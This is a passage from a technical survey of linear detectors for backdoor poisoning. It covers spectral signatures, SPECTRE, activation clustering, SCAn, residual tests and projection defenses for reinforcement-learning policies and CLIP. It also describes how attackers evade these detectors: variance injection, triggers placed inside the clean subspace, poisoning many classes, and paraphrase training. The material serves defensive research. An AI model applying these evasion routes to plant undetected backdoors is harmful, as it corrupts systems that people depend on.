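Here $\operatorname{Tr}Q$ is the sum of the weights that $Q$ gives to the principal directions. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the squared length divided by $k$, and letting $\alpha$ grow without limit gives the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which gives the top direction a weight of $e^4\approx55$ and a direction with variance 1 a weight of 1. In the quiet-shift example with 64 dimensions, the poisoned direction would carry about 46% of the total weight. The score is a weighted sum of squared projections onto fixed directions, so SPECTRE is a linear detector in the sense used here.

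The compromise helps because poison does not always occupy one direction. When 500 poisoned images shared a single-pixel trigger, the top direction alone missed 118 of them, squared length missed 3, and the quantum entropy score missed none. When 62 poisoned images were divided among three different pixels, squared length missed 22, while the top direction and the quantum entropy score missed 5 each.

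The number of dimensions, $k$, matters even more. Too few can exclude the poison's direction, while too many include directions where the clean data are irregular enough to mislead the covariance estimate. Detecting one attack required a $k$ of at most 55, and detecting another required at least 85. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values. For each one, they remove the suspects, whiten the whole class with the covariance of the remaining examples, and average the suspects' scores. A high average suggests that the removed examples were unusual, so they choose the $k$ with the highest average. This removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed $k$ of 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case.

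The same average is also highest for the target class, so it can be used to identify that class. This worked in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time.

### What whitening gained on CIFAR-10

Most of the experiments put triggers on truck images and labeled them "deer". Some attacks divided the poisoned images among several triggers and combined the triggers at test time, which spreads the poison over more directions. The percentages are attack success rates, and the last two were measured after removal and retraining.

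| Trigger | Poisoned images added to 5,000 | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, on separate images | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

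With 125 single-pixel images, spectral signatures made the attack stronger, because removing clean images raised the share of poison in what was left.

The result for 250 single-pixel images is much worse than Tran and colleagues reported for their own method with the same amount of poison. With only one pair of classes, we can't tell whether the classes, the pixel or the implementation caused the difference. SPECTRE's advantage is more convincing because it held for all fifteen pixel and periodic attacks that Hayase and colleagues list, with attack success never above 0.4%.

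The experiments also included correctly labeled poison, made from images of deer altered to be hard to classify and marked with small patches in the corners. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all nine runs. Spectral signatures removed all the poison in two of the three runs with 250 poisoned images, but at most 28 images in any of the six runs with 125 or 62. SPECTRE therefore does not require poison to be mislabeled, though these images were unusual in other ways besides carrying a trigger.

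Later attacks on images have been harder for the method to detect. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), for example, its accuracy never exceeded 50% on one of the image sets.

### Whitening with the wrong covariance

A simpler method would whiten the class with its own covariance, poison included. But whitening data with their own covariance $\Sigma$ gives

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}=I,$$

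so every direction has variance 1, including the one the poison had enlarged. The added variance was the clue, and the whitening has divided it out.

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) constructs a case in which both this method and plain spectral signatures fail. Clean examples have a large variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction except one, $u$, where it is much smaller. The poisoned examples all lie at a single point some distance out along $u$.

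Suppose, for example, that the clean variance is 1 along $u$ and 100 in every other direction, and that 5% of the class is poison at a distance of 10 along $u$. The class variance is then 0.95 + 4.75 = 5.7 along $u$ and 95 in the other directions. Spectral signatures therefore scores examples along one of the other directions, where every poisoned example projects to the centre and gets the lowest possible score. If the defender removes the highest-scoring 7.5% of the class, every removed example is clean, and the poison fraction rises from 5% to 5.4%.

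Whitening with the covariance of the whole class makes the variance 1 in every direction, so the top direction is random. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $u$. Whitening with the clean covariance instead leaves a variance of 5.7 along $u$ and 0.95 elsewhere, which makes the poison easy to find.

Hayase and colleagues compared no whitening, whitening with the contaminated covariance, and whitening with the robust estimate, keeping the other steps the same. The table gives the combined share of poisoned images removed across two single-trigger attacks, two divided attacks and two attacks with correct labels.

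| Poisoned images per attack | No whitening | Contaminated covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 88% | 99% |
| 250 | 43% | 69% | 99% |
| 125 | 11% | 54% | 99% |

Contaminated whitening did better than the construction suggests, and better overall than no whitening. This is probably because the construction assumes a score based only on the top direction, whereas the quantum entropy score also counts distance in the other directions. An example far from the center after whitening can therefore have a high score even when no direction has unusual variance. Contaminated whitening still failed badly against some attacks, and removed none of the 125 images in one that used a divided periodic trigger.

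### What the robust estimate guarantees

If the clean data are Gaussian and plentiful, the robust estimator that SPECTRE uses estimates the whitened covariance to within a constant times $e\log(1/e)$, wherever the attacker puts the poison. The poison adds about $e\rho^2$ to the variance along its own direction. This exceeds the estimation error only if $\rho^2$ exceeds a constant times $\log(1/e)$.

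Wang, Hayase and colleagues prove a theorem of nearly this form. If $\rho$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/e)+\xi}$, where $\xi<1$ bounds the whitened variance of the poison, filtering reduces the poison fraction from $e$ to at most a constant times $e^m$. A larger separation allows a larger exponent $m$. As $e$ shrinks, the required separation grows far more slowly than the $\sqrt{6/e}$ in the condition for spectral signatures. Reducing the poison from 5% to 0.1% multiplies $\sqrt{\log(1/e)}$ by about 1.5 and $\sqrt{6/e}$ by about 7.

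The guarantee requires on the order of $d^2/e^3$ examples, which is more than 30 million for 64 dimensions and 5% poison, before constants and logarithms. Estimating the covariance alone requires on the order of $d^2/e^2$, or about 1.6 million, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images. The theorem explains why robust whitening can work, but the evidence that SPECTRE works on real images is experimental.

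Wang, Hayase and colleagues also found that removing most of the poison is not enough in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data and the server never sees individual examples. They applied SPECTRE to each client's average representation and filtered out suspicious clients in every round. A few malicious clients got through each time, and over many rounds the model still learned the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with 15% malicious clients, attack success reached 76%. It was 1.4% when they trained a second model with the filter, stopped its training early, and used its prediction whenever the main model predicted the target class.

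### Splitting a class in two

Whitening is used to find a direction with too much variance, whereas a test for two groups checks for a gap between poisoned and clean examples. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason that a network assigns clean examples to the target class because it recognizes that class's own features, but assigns poisoned examples to it because it recognizes the source class's features plus the trigger. Their method, activation clustering, needs no trusted clean data.

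The defender takes the last hidden layer's activations for each example in one class and reduces them to ten numbers by independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data are far from bell-shaped. The defender then splits the examples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes. The boundary between the clusters is flat, so the split is linear.

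Chen and colleagues found that independent components worked better than principal components. The standard algorithms for finding independent components first whiten the data with their own covariance, which removes differences in variance between directions but not differences in the shape of the distribution. A large group with a small one some distance away has a distribution that is far from bell-shaped, so these algorithms may find the direction separating the groups even though its variance no longer stands out.

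K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contains any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to do this.

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without one cluster and let it classify the missing examples. If more of them go to some other class than to their given label, the cluster counts as poisoned.
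- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split about evenly, and at worst 70 to 30. A much smaller cluster suggests poison.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the other one. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

Reclassification worked best and gave the right answer for every class tested, but it depends on the poisoned images being mislabeled. If an image of a deer contains a trigger but is correctly labeled, a network trained without it would probably still classify it as a deer, and the cluster would wrongly pass as clean.

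On handwritten digits with 10% poison in each class, the method correctly classified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. Its accuracy stayed above 99.8% when Chen and colleagues merged three digits into one class, even though the clean examples then contained subgroups.

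These were easy conditions, with plenty of falsely labeled poison. Hayase and colleagues ran two-cluster k-means on CIFAR-10 representations, and the single-pixel attack still succeeded at least 82% of the time after removal and retraining. Their version omitted independent component analysis and removed randomly chosen examples from the suspect cluster, so it was not a full test of activation clustering. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that poisoned and clean representations separate poorly for single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10.

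K-means, like spectral signatures, can miss the poison when the clean examples vary much more in another direction. It searches for the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre. Splitting off the poison reduces this distance by $e(1-e)|D|^2$, the same term that the offset adds to the covariance. Cutting a Gaussian clean group in half reduces it by $2/\pi\approx0.64$ times the variance along the cut. If the poison is shifted by 5 along a low-variance direction and the clean variance is 25 along the high-variance one, the reductions are 1.19 and 15.9, so k-means on the original data would cut the clean examples in half. After whitening with the clean covariance, the reductions are 1.19 and 0.64, so splitting off the poison reduces the distance more.

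### SCAn

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines clustering with whitening of this kind. Its detector, SCAn, treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which all members of a class share, and a variation, such as pose or lighting in photographs of faces. It assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. If so, the defender can estimate that distribution from a trusted set of clean images from all classes and apply that estimate to a class that may be poisoned.

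1. Estimate the covariance of the variation, $S_\varepsilon$, from the clean set.
2. Divide each class into two groups. Begin with a random division, compute the two means, reassign each example to the nearer mean with distances measured after whitening by $S_\varepsilon$, and repeat. This is essentially k-means in whitened coordinates.
3. Measure how much better two means fit the class than one:

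$$J=\sum_r\left[(r-\mu)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu)-(r-\mu_{g(r)})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{g(r)})\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the class and $\mu_{g(r)}$ is the mean of the group that contains $r$.

4. Compare $J$, after rescaling, with its median over all classes, and report any class that lies too far above it.

If the two groups are exactly the poison and the clean data, $J$ equals $n\,e(1-e)\rho^2$. In a class of 5,000, the quiet shift gives about 5,900. A clean class of that size still scores about $0.64n$, or 3,200, because cutting it in half also improves the fit. Comparing the score with those of other classes is therefore essential, and this assumes that most of them are clean.

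Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for backdoors that work only on images from a particular source class. To create one, the attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes but labels them correctly, so the network has to learn the combination of trigger and source class. The poisoned representations then mix with the clean ones in the two leading principal directions, and methods that rely on a clear gap between them fail. The table gives the share of clean classes falsely reported as poisoned at a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned classes.

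| Data | Backdoor | Activation clustering | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Any source class | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | One source class | 77.5% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any source class | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | One source class | 21.1% | 0% |

SCAn had 1,000 clean images in this comparison and activation clustering had none, so part of its advantage may come from the clean data. But SCAn still worked on traffic signs when the clean set was only 0.3% of the data, and in another test when 17% of the images in the clean set were poisoned.

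Poisoned images made up a large share of the target class in these experiments. The 800 poisoned traffic signs were 2% of a training set with 43 classes, so they would have made up nearly half of an average-sized target class. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 poisoned images were a sixth of the target class. By the earlier calculation, separating the poison gives a better k-means split than dividing the clean data in half only if the whitened offset is above about 3.7 at 5% poison, or about 8 at 1%. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognize new ones as they arrive.

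An attacker can also raise the median by poisoning many classes at once. With a clean set of 1% of the training data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half the classes were targets. Beyond that point, the attack became less effective. On ImageNet, its success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%, and the network's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.3% to 71.1%.

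## Measuring how far an example lies from the clean subspace

The detectors described so far find poisoned examples as a group, from the extra variance or second cluster they add to a class. A defender with a trusted clean set can test each example separately by measuring its distance from the subspace that clean data occupy. This distance, called the residual, is large when a trigger adds something that clean data rarely contain. Some triggers bring an example closer to the clean subspace, so a small residual does not prove that an example is clean.

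### From a clean set to a flagged example

The defender works with representations, or with raw inputs if those are already lists of meaningful measurements.

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ of the clean examples and their principal directions.
2. Keep the $k$ directions with the largest variance and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. They span the clean subspace.
3. Project each suspect example $x$ onto that subspace, which gives $\hat x=\mu+UU^\top(x-\mu)$.
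4. Measure what the projection leaves out. The residual is $r(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert$.
5. Flag $x$ if its residual is above a high quantile of the clean residuals. Uddin and colleagues use the 99th percentile, which should flag about 1% of clean data.

It is safer to fit the subspace and set the threshold on different clean examples. A subspace fits the examples used to compute it better than new ones, so the residuals of those examples are too small and make the threshold too low. With 21 clean examples and 20 directions, for instance, all 21 residuals are zero and the test flags almost every new example.

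The test is linear and unlabelled, but it needs a trusted clean set, which spectral signatures do not.

### Quiet directions and loud ones

Spectral signatures use the direction in which the class varies most. The residual excludes the directions in which clean data vary most and weights all the others equally. One method can therefore easily detect a trigger that the other misses.

In the class from the previous section, clean examples have variance 25 along one of 64 directions and 1 along each of the others. If the clean subspace is the high-variance direction, the squared residuals of clean examples average 63, with a standard deviation of about 11. Shifting poisoned examples by 5 along a low-variance direction adds 25 to their average squared residual, which gives an AUROC of about 0.9. Spectral signatures missed this shift when 5% of the examples were poisoned. A shift of 30 along the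 high-variance direction leaves the residuals unchanged, although spectral signatures separate these poisoned examples almost perfectly.

Even for the quiet shift, the residual does worse than a detector that uses the shift's exact direction, because it also includes the ordinary variation in 62 other quiet directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the residual's AUROC for the same shift would be only about 0.58. A faint trigger can be hard to detect in a large representation even if it lies entirely outside the clean subspace.

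The residual of a poisoned example doesn't depend on the poison fraction, which makes it useful against attacks like those of Souly and colleagues, whose poison was probably too rare to affect the variance much. But the number of false alarms grows with the size of the dataset.

### How a trigger can lower the residual

Only the part of an example outside the clean subspace contributes to its residual. Let $c$ be that part for an input without the trigger, and let $t$ be the part of the trigger's change that lies outside the subspace. With the trigger, the squared residual is

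$$\lVert c+t\rVert^2=\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert t\rVert^2+2\,c^\top t .$$

Adding a trigger to an input changes its squared residual to the original squared residual, plus the squared length of the trigger's component orthogonal to the clean subspace, plus twice the inner product of that component and the original residual vector. The inner product is negative when the trigger pushes against the input's original deviation from the subspace.

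Suppose two directions lie outside the subspace and a clean example has $c=(2,0)$, so its residual is 2. A fixed trigger that adds $(0,3)$ moves it to $(2,3)$, and the residual rises to $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$. A trigger that depends on the input could instead cancel half of $c$ by adding $(-1,0)$. The squared residual is then $4+1-4=1$, so the residual falls to 1 and the triggered input looks more normal than the original.

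Adding a fixed trigger to every example in a dataset raises the average squared residual by exactly $\lVert t\rVert^2$, because the vectors $c$ average to zero over clean data and so do their inner products with $t$. Individual examples can still move closer to the subspace. If clean data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 along $t$, a fixed trigger of length 3 lowers the residual of about 7% of examples.

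A trigger that depends on the input can lower nearly every residual. For example, a trigger that halved $c$ for every input would halve every residual, and the test would then tend to rank poisoned examples as cleaner than clean ones. Blurring would probably have this effect on raw pixels, since fine detail tends to lie in low-variance directions. The change made by a pasted patch also depends on the input, because the patch erases whatever it covers. If the covered pixels varied a lot between images in ways the subspace did not capture, the patch could remove more of the residual than it added.

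Uddin and colleagues found this inversion in radio-network data, where triggered windows had lower residuals than clean ones. A defender could also flag unusually small residuals, but this would flag the most typical clean examples, and the defender would have to accept these false positives without knowing whether the trigger lowers residuals.

The trigger lowers a poisoned example's residual, but false labels can hide this effect in a training set, because being in the wrong class may raise the residual by more.

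### Choosing the number of directions

If $k$ is too small, the residual includes a lot of clean variation, which hides the trigger. If $k$ is too large, the clean subspace includes directions that the trigger uses, so the residual excludes them.

Suppose clean data are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 2 along three directions and 1 along the other 61. A trigger moves each poisoned example by 3 along the second direction and 4 along the third, for a total distance of 5.

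| Directions kept | Average rise in the squared residual | Standard deviation of clean squared residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 146 |
| 1 | 25 | 37 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 |

Keeping two directions works best, even though it gives up part of the trigger. Keeping a third makes the trigger undetectable.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot make this comparison. Defenders usually sort the clean variances from largest to smallest instead, and cut where they drop sharply. This is a sensible way to summarize clean data, but an attacker has no reason to confine the trigger to the low-variance directions below the cutoff.

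### Origins in network monitoring

The residual test is older than backdoor attacks. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) used it to find sudden changes in the traffic between two points of an internet backbone, such as those an attack or a faulty router might cause. The paper took the method from industrial process control, where engineers used it to find faults.

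Each data point covered ten minutes and had 41 or 49 coordinates, one for the total traffic on each link. Most of the variance lay along three or four principal directions, and the leading ones followed the daily rise and fall of traffic. Lakhina and colleagues kept the principal directions that came before the first one along which some measurement was more than three standard deviations from the mean. This gave four directions in all three of their week-long datasets. They set the threshold with a formula that gives a chosen false-alarm rate if the data are Gaussian.

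To check the results, they fitted regular cycles to the traffic between each pair of points and treated the largest departures as real anomalies. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the residual test detected 21 of 26 anomalies and raised 11 false alarms in 2,998 other measurements. Some of these errors may come from the cycle-fitting method, which also made mistakes.

Lakhina and colleagues recognized that an anomaly entirely inside the normal subspace would leave no residual. They considered this very unlikely because the anomaly would have to align perfectly with the subspace. That assumption is reasonable for accidental anomalies, but an attacker might arrange the alignment.

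They also showed that detection is guaranteed if the off-subspace part of the change is more than twice as long as the threshold. A normal measurement has a residual no greater than the threshold, so it can cancel less than half of such a change, and what remains is still above the threshold.

The subspace in these experiments was fitted to the same week of traffic that contained the anomalies, so the fitting data were not clean. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. In tests on traffic from one of the same networks, the attacker added irregular extra traffic to a route for a week before flooding it. This raised the variance along that route and tilted the normal subspace toward it, so the flood left a smaller residual.

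When fitted to clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. It missed about 8% when the attacker had increased traffic on the route's links by 4%, and 24% when the increase was 10%. An attacker who raised the volume by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of evading detection. Keeping more principal directions did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) then introduced a defense that replaces the ordinary principal directions with a robust estimate, much as SPECTRE later did with the covariance.

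The same thing can happen with a poisoned training set. In the 64-dimensional example, the quiet shift gives its direction the second-highest variance in the class. A defender who fits two or more directions to the suspect class will therefore include the poison's direction in the supposedly clean subspace. Spectral signatures rely on the extra variance that poison adds, but that variance harms a residual test that has no trusted clean set.

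### Removing a trigger by projection

A defender can also use the clean subspace to remove a trigger from a live input. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) develops this defense for policies, which are networks that choose actions from observations of their surroundings. The defense is meant for a user who has downloaded a policy that may contain a backdoor and lacks the resources to train another. The user first runs the policy for a while where no attacker can interfere, and estimates the clean subspace from the observations it receives there. From then on, the policy receives only the projection of each observation onto that subspace.

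The key assumption is that the trigger lies entirely outside the clean subspace. An exact projection onto that subspace then removes the trigger, even if the attacker adapts it to everything that has happened so far. Bharti and colleagues also assume that triggered observations have a bounded average length and that the policy is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its action probabilities for two observations differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

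Their guarantee concerns the total reward, with each step's reward between 0 and 1 and later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With enough clean observations, the policy very probably loses at most

$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}\;+\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the clean variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The proof divides the loss into three parts. Projection removes some genuine detail from clean observations, which costs the policy at most the first term. The trigger costs it nothing, because the projection of the trigger is zero. The last part, $\varepsilon$, comes from estimating the subspace with a finite sample. The number of clean observations needed grows with the number of dimensions, and grows quickly as the gap narrows between the smallest variance kept and the largest one discarded.

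This guarantee is of little use unless clean data have almost no variation outside the subspace. At $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible total reward is 100 and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, so the first term is below 100 only if $L$ times the square root of the discarded variance is less than 0.01.

Bharti and colleagues tested the defense on two Atari games in conditions close to this ideal. In Boxing, the policy's input was 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger set one byte, otherwise always zero, to 255. In Breakout, the input was 28,224 pixel values, and the trigger was a 6×6 square near the top left. They discarded only directions along which the clean data had a variance below $10^{-10}$. The policy regained its clean performance in both games, with at most 24 clean samples in Boxing and 36,864 in Breakout.

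Keeping too few or too many directions reduced performance. The best choices were about 24 of the 32 dimensions in Boxing and about 20,000 of the 28,224 in Breakout, so the clean subspace included most of the dimensions.

Detection and projection can fail on different triggers. If a trigger is orthogonal to the clean subspace but has a very small norm, the residual may stay within its normal range, so detection misses the trigger even though projection removes it. A trigger with a large norm that lies partly inside the subspace may be detected, but enough of it may remain after projection to activate the backdoor.

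The defense is also slow for large inputs. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (2024), a post on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, notes that the defense filters out a standard trigger in Breakout but needs a lot of computing time. Bharti and colleagues estimate that the work at each step grows with the square of the number of dimensions. For Breakout, that square is about 800 million.

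Bharti and colleagues list their assumption about the trigger's location as a limitation. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) studies triggers that may well violate it. These "in-distribution" triggers fit the normal environment but require a combination of conditions that almost never occurs naturally. Such a trigger can lie inside the clean subspace because the subspace describes only the directions in which clean data vary, not which combinations of values are common.

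### A subspace made from captions

Two recent methods apply similar ideas after training. Neither screens a training set, so their results don't show how well residuals would detect poisoned training examples.

CLIP represents images and captions as points in the same space, with each image near text that describes it. In *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) screen the images that a backdoored CLIP model receives in use. They found that a clean image lies near its predicted caption and other texts with the same meaning, while a poisoned image lies near the attacker's target caption but far from paraphrases of it.

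For each image, the detector takes the caption that CLIP predicts, gathers texts with the same meaning, and builds a low-dimensional subspace from them. It then searches this subspace for the region that best separates clean from poisoned images, and flags images far from that region as poisoned. The subspace's directions change with the predicted caption, so the method as a whole is not a linear detector in the sense used here.

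Song and colleagues report that the method did significantly better than existing detectors against leading attacks and remained robust across several datasets. The method relies on the trigger leading to one particular wording, so an attacker who trained the backdoor on many paraphrases of the target caption could probably weaken the signal.

### Searching outside a class's own features

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) consider a defender who has a trained network and a few clean images, but no access to the training data. The defender wants to know whether the network contains a backdoor and, if so, which class it targets. For each class, an existing method called MMBD searches for the input that gives that class the largest margin over the others. The trigger should make the target class's margin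 unusually large. But a class with distinctive features of its own can also have an unusually large margin, and a faint trigger may add little to the target class's margin.

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) steers the search away from the class's own features. The reasoning is simplest for a linear classifier, which scores an input $y$ for a class by $w^\top y$. If training makes $w$ a weighted sum of the class's examples, then for a clean class, any $y$ orthogonal to all of them scores zero. For the backdoor's target class, $w$ also includes a multiple of a poisoned example. The highest score for a unit-length $y$ orthogonal to the clean examples is then the length of the part of $w$ outside their span. This length is again a residual, but of the classifier's weights instead of a data point.

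The argument assumes that the poisoned example lies at least partly outside the span of the clean ones. In a class with more examples than dimensions, the clean examples would normally span the whole space and leave no residual. For real networks, Yang, Miller and Kesidis use a less strict version with ten clean images per class. They learn which internal features the network needs to recognize the class, then penalize similarity to the clean images in those features during the search.

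They tested CSO against attacks that used the lowest poison fraction at which the backdoor still worked well. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10, with poison fractions given as a share of the whole training set. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

| Attack | Poison fraction | Correct with MMBD | Correct with MMBD and CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 86% | 96% |
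| Small patch, any source class | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Correctly labeled poison | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| Reduced color depth, any source class | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| Small patch, one source class | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Slight warping, one source class | 5% | 0% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials, but these covered only ten networks with five random starts each, so the uncertainty is considerable. MMBD alone uses no clean images, so some of the gain from adding CSO could come from the extra data. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that makes the network assign images to a given class, allows a better-controlled comparison because it had ten clean images per class with or without CSO. Adding CSO improved it against most of the CIFAR-10 attacks too, though its accuracy on unpoisoned networks fell from 72% to 70%.

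Yang, Miller and Kesidis also measured how closely triggered images from other classes resembled clean target-class images in the features that identify the class. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a late layer of the network, the average similarity between triggered and clean images was 0.21 to 0.63, depending on the attack, compared with 0.50 to 0.77 among clean target-class images. The resemblance was closest for the reduced-color trigger, one of the hardest to detect.

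They then designed a trigger to defeat CSO by blending pieces of a dog's face into other images, with "dog" as the target class. At the strongest blend, the cosine similarity to real dogs was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.67 among real dogs, but MMBD with CSO still succeeded in 90% of trials. The trigger probably did not lie inside the dog subspace. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to another has a component perpendicular to it that is 77% of its own length, so the search still had a large component to find.

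## A trigger placed inside the clean subspace

The residual test and the projection defence both miss any part of a trigger that lies inside the clean subspace. Uddin and colleagues measured how much of a trigger lay outside the subspace and how well removal and detection worked when that share was small. Projection cancelled the backdoor's effect completely when the whole trigger lay outside, but failed against three of four attacks when the trigger altered the measurements the network bases its decisions on.

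### A policy that controls a mobile network

Open RAN is a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable software parts. An outside vendor can sell an operator the program that allocates radio capacity, and that program may be a trained policy with a backdoor in it. The attacker later activates the backdoor by tampering with the telemetry the policy reads. Uddin and colleagues assume the operator cannot inspect or retrain the policy, but can first run it in a test cell where nobody tampers with the telemetry.

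The policy takes as input eight measurements at each of 20 time steps, or 160 numbers per window. The measurements are the bitrate, error rate and coding scheme in each direction, plus the received signal strength and signal-to-noise ratio. All are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The policy then chooses between two actions, one that maintains the quality of service and one that degrades it.

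The defence, ORAN-DEFEND, fits a 20-dimensional clean subspace to 2,048 clean windows. It raises an alarm when a window has a large residual, and it passes only the projection of each window to the policy.

The four attacks come from earlier research. TrojDRL shows the trigger throughout half of the training episodes, SleeperNets shows it during one stretch of an episode, and BadRL shows it only at the steps where the choice of action matters most. Q-Incept inserts invented experiences into the stored data that the policy learns from. In all four, the trigger makes the connection look worse than it is, with lower bitrates, more errors and a more cautious coding scheme.

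ORAN-DEFEND computes the residual from live telemetry rather than from a network's representations, so the residual would be the same even if the policy had never learned the backdoor.

### The off-subspace fraction

Let $\Delta$ be the change that the trigger makes to a window, and let the columns of $U$ be the directions of the clean subspace. The off-subspace fraction is

$$\eta=\frac{\lVert (I-UU^\top)\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

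It is 1 for a trigger entirely outside the clean subspace and 0 for one entirely inside.

Suppose the telemetry has only two standardized numbers, bitrate and signal quality, with a correlation of 0.9. Clean windows lie close to the rising diagonal, which serves as the clean subspace. A trigger that lowers the bitrate by 3 and leaves the signal quality unchanged moves the window 2.1 along the diagonal and 2.1 away from it, so $\eta$ is 0.71. A trigger that lowers both numbers by 3 moves the window down the diagonal, so $\eta$ is 0 and the window looks like an ordinary period of bad reception.

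Uddin and colleagues call $\eta$ an "energy fraction", but it is a ratio of lengths, and energy usually means squared length. A trigger with an $\eta$ of 36% has only 13% of its squared length outside the subspace. Because the parts inside and outside the subspace are at right angles, the part inside is 93% as long as the whole trigger.

A trigger pointing in a random direction would have about $\sqrt{140/160}$, or 94%, of its length outside the subspace, because 140 of the 160 dimensions are outside it. A trigger with only 36% of its length outside therefore follows the ordinary variation of the telemetry closely.

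### Triggers confined outside the subspace

In the first set of experiments, Uddin and colleagues computed the change each attack would make, deleted the part inside the clean subspace and used the rest as the trigger in both training and testing. The residual separated triggered from clean windows with an AUROC of 0.98 for TrojDRL and Q-Incept, 0.99 for SleeperNets and 1.00 for BadRL. Projection restored all of the reward lost to each attack (100% recovery).

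The recovery is complete because the part of the trigger that survives projection was deleted when the trigger was made. Projection removes the rest exactly, so the policy receives the same projected window as it would without the attack. The experiment confirms that the policy still acts well on projected windows. It does not show that projection would remove real triggers, because an attacker would have no reason to delete the part that survives.

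The AUROC values are more informative because they depend on the trigger's length relative to ordinary residuals. But they come from triggers that lie completely outside the subspace, which is the easiest case for this detector.

Uddin and colleagues also present the results as an instance of the guarantee that Bharti and colleagues proved for projection, but that guarantee is very weak here. Even with 80 directions kept, the discarded variance was 0.69. With a discount factor of 0.99, this makes the bound on the loss about 8,300 times the policy's Lipschitz constant $L$, while the largest possible reward is 100. When deployed, this kind of policy normally always takes the action with the higher rating. It then switches abruptly from one action to the other, so it has no finite $L$.

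### What full recovery is worth

The reward has two parts, the change in quality of service and a fixed penalty for each harmful action. When Uddin and colleagues varied the penalty, the return under attack was −0.16 with no penalty, −2.54 with a penalty of 0.06 and −4.91 with 0.12. Over a 50-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.12 at every step adds up to 4.74, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the damage, as one would expect if the policy acts on recorded telemetry, which its actions cannot change.

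Recovery therefore roughly measures how many harmful actions the defence prevents. The other action is always correct, so a defence that ignored the telemetry and always chose that action would score 100%.

This leniency may explain why so little clean data was enough. Uddin and colleagues report full recovery with $n=8$, where $n$ is elsewhere the number of clean windows. Eight windows span at most seven directions around their mean, far fewer than the 20 that the defence is supposed to keep. (They also describe the eight as episodes, which would supply up to 400 windows.)

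Projection seems to perform worse in tasks where the right action keeps changing. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested Bharti and colleagues' projection defence against the TrojDRL attack on three Atari games. The table gives average scores.

| Game | No attack, no defence | No attack, projection | Attack, no defence | Attack, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
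| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

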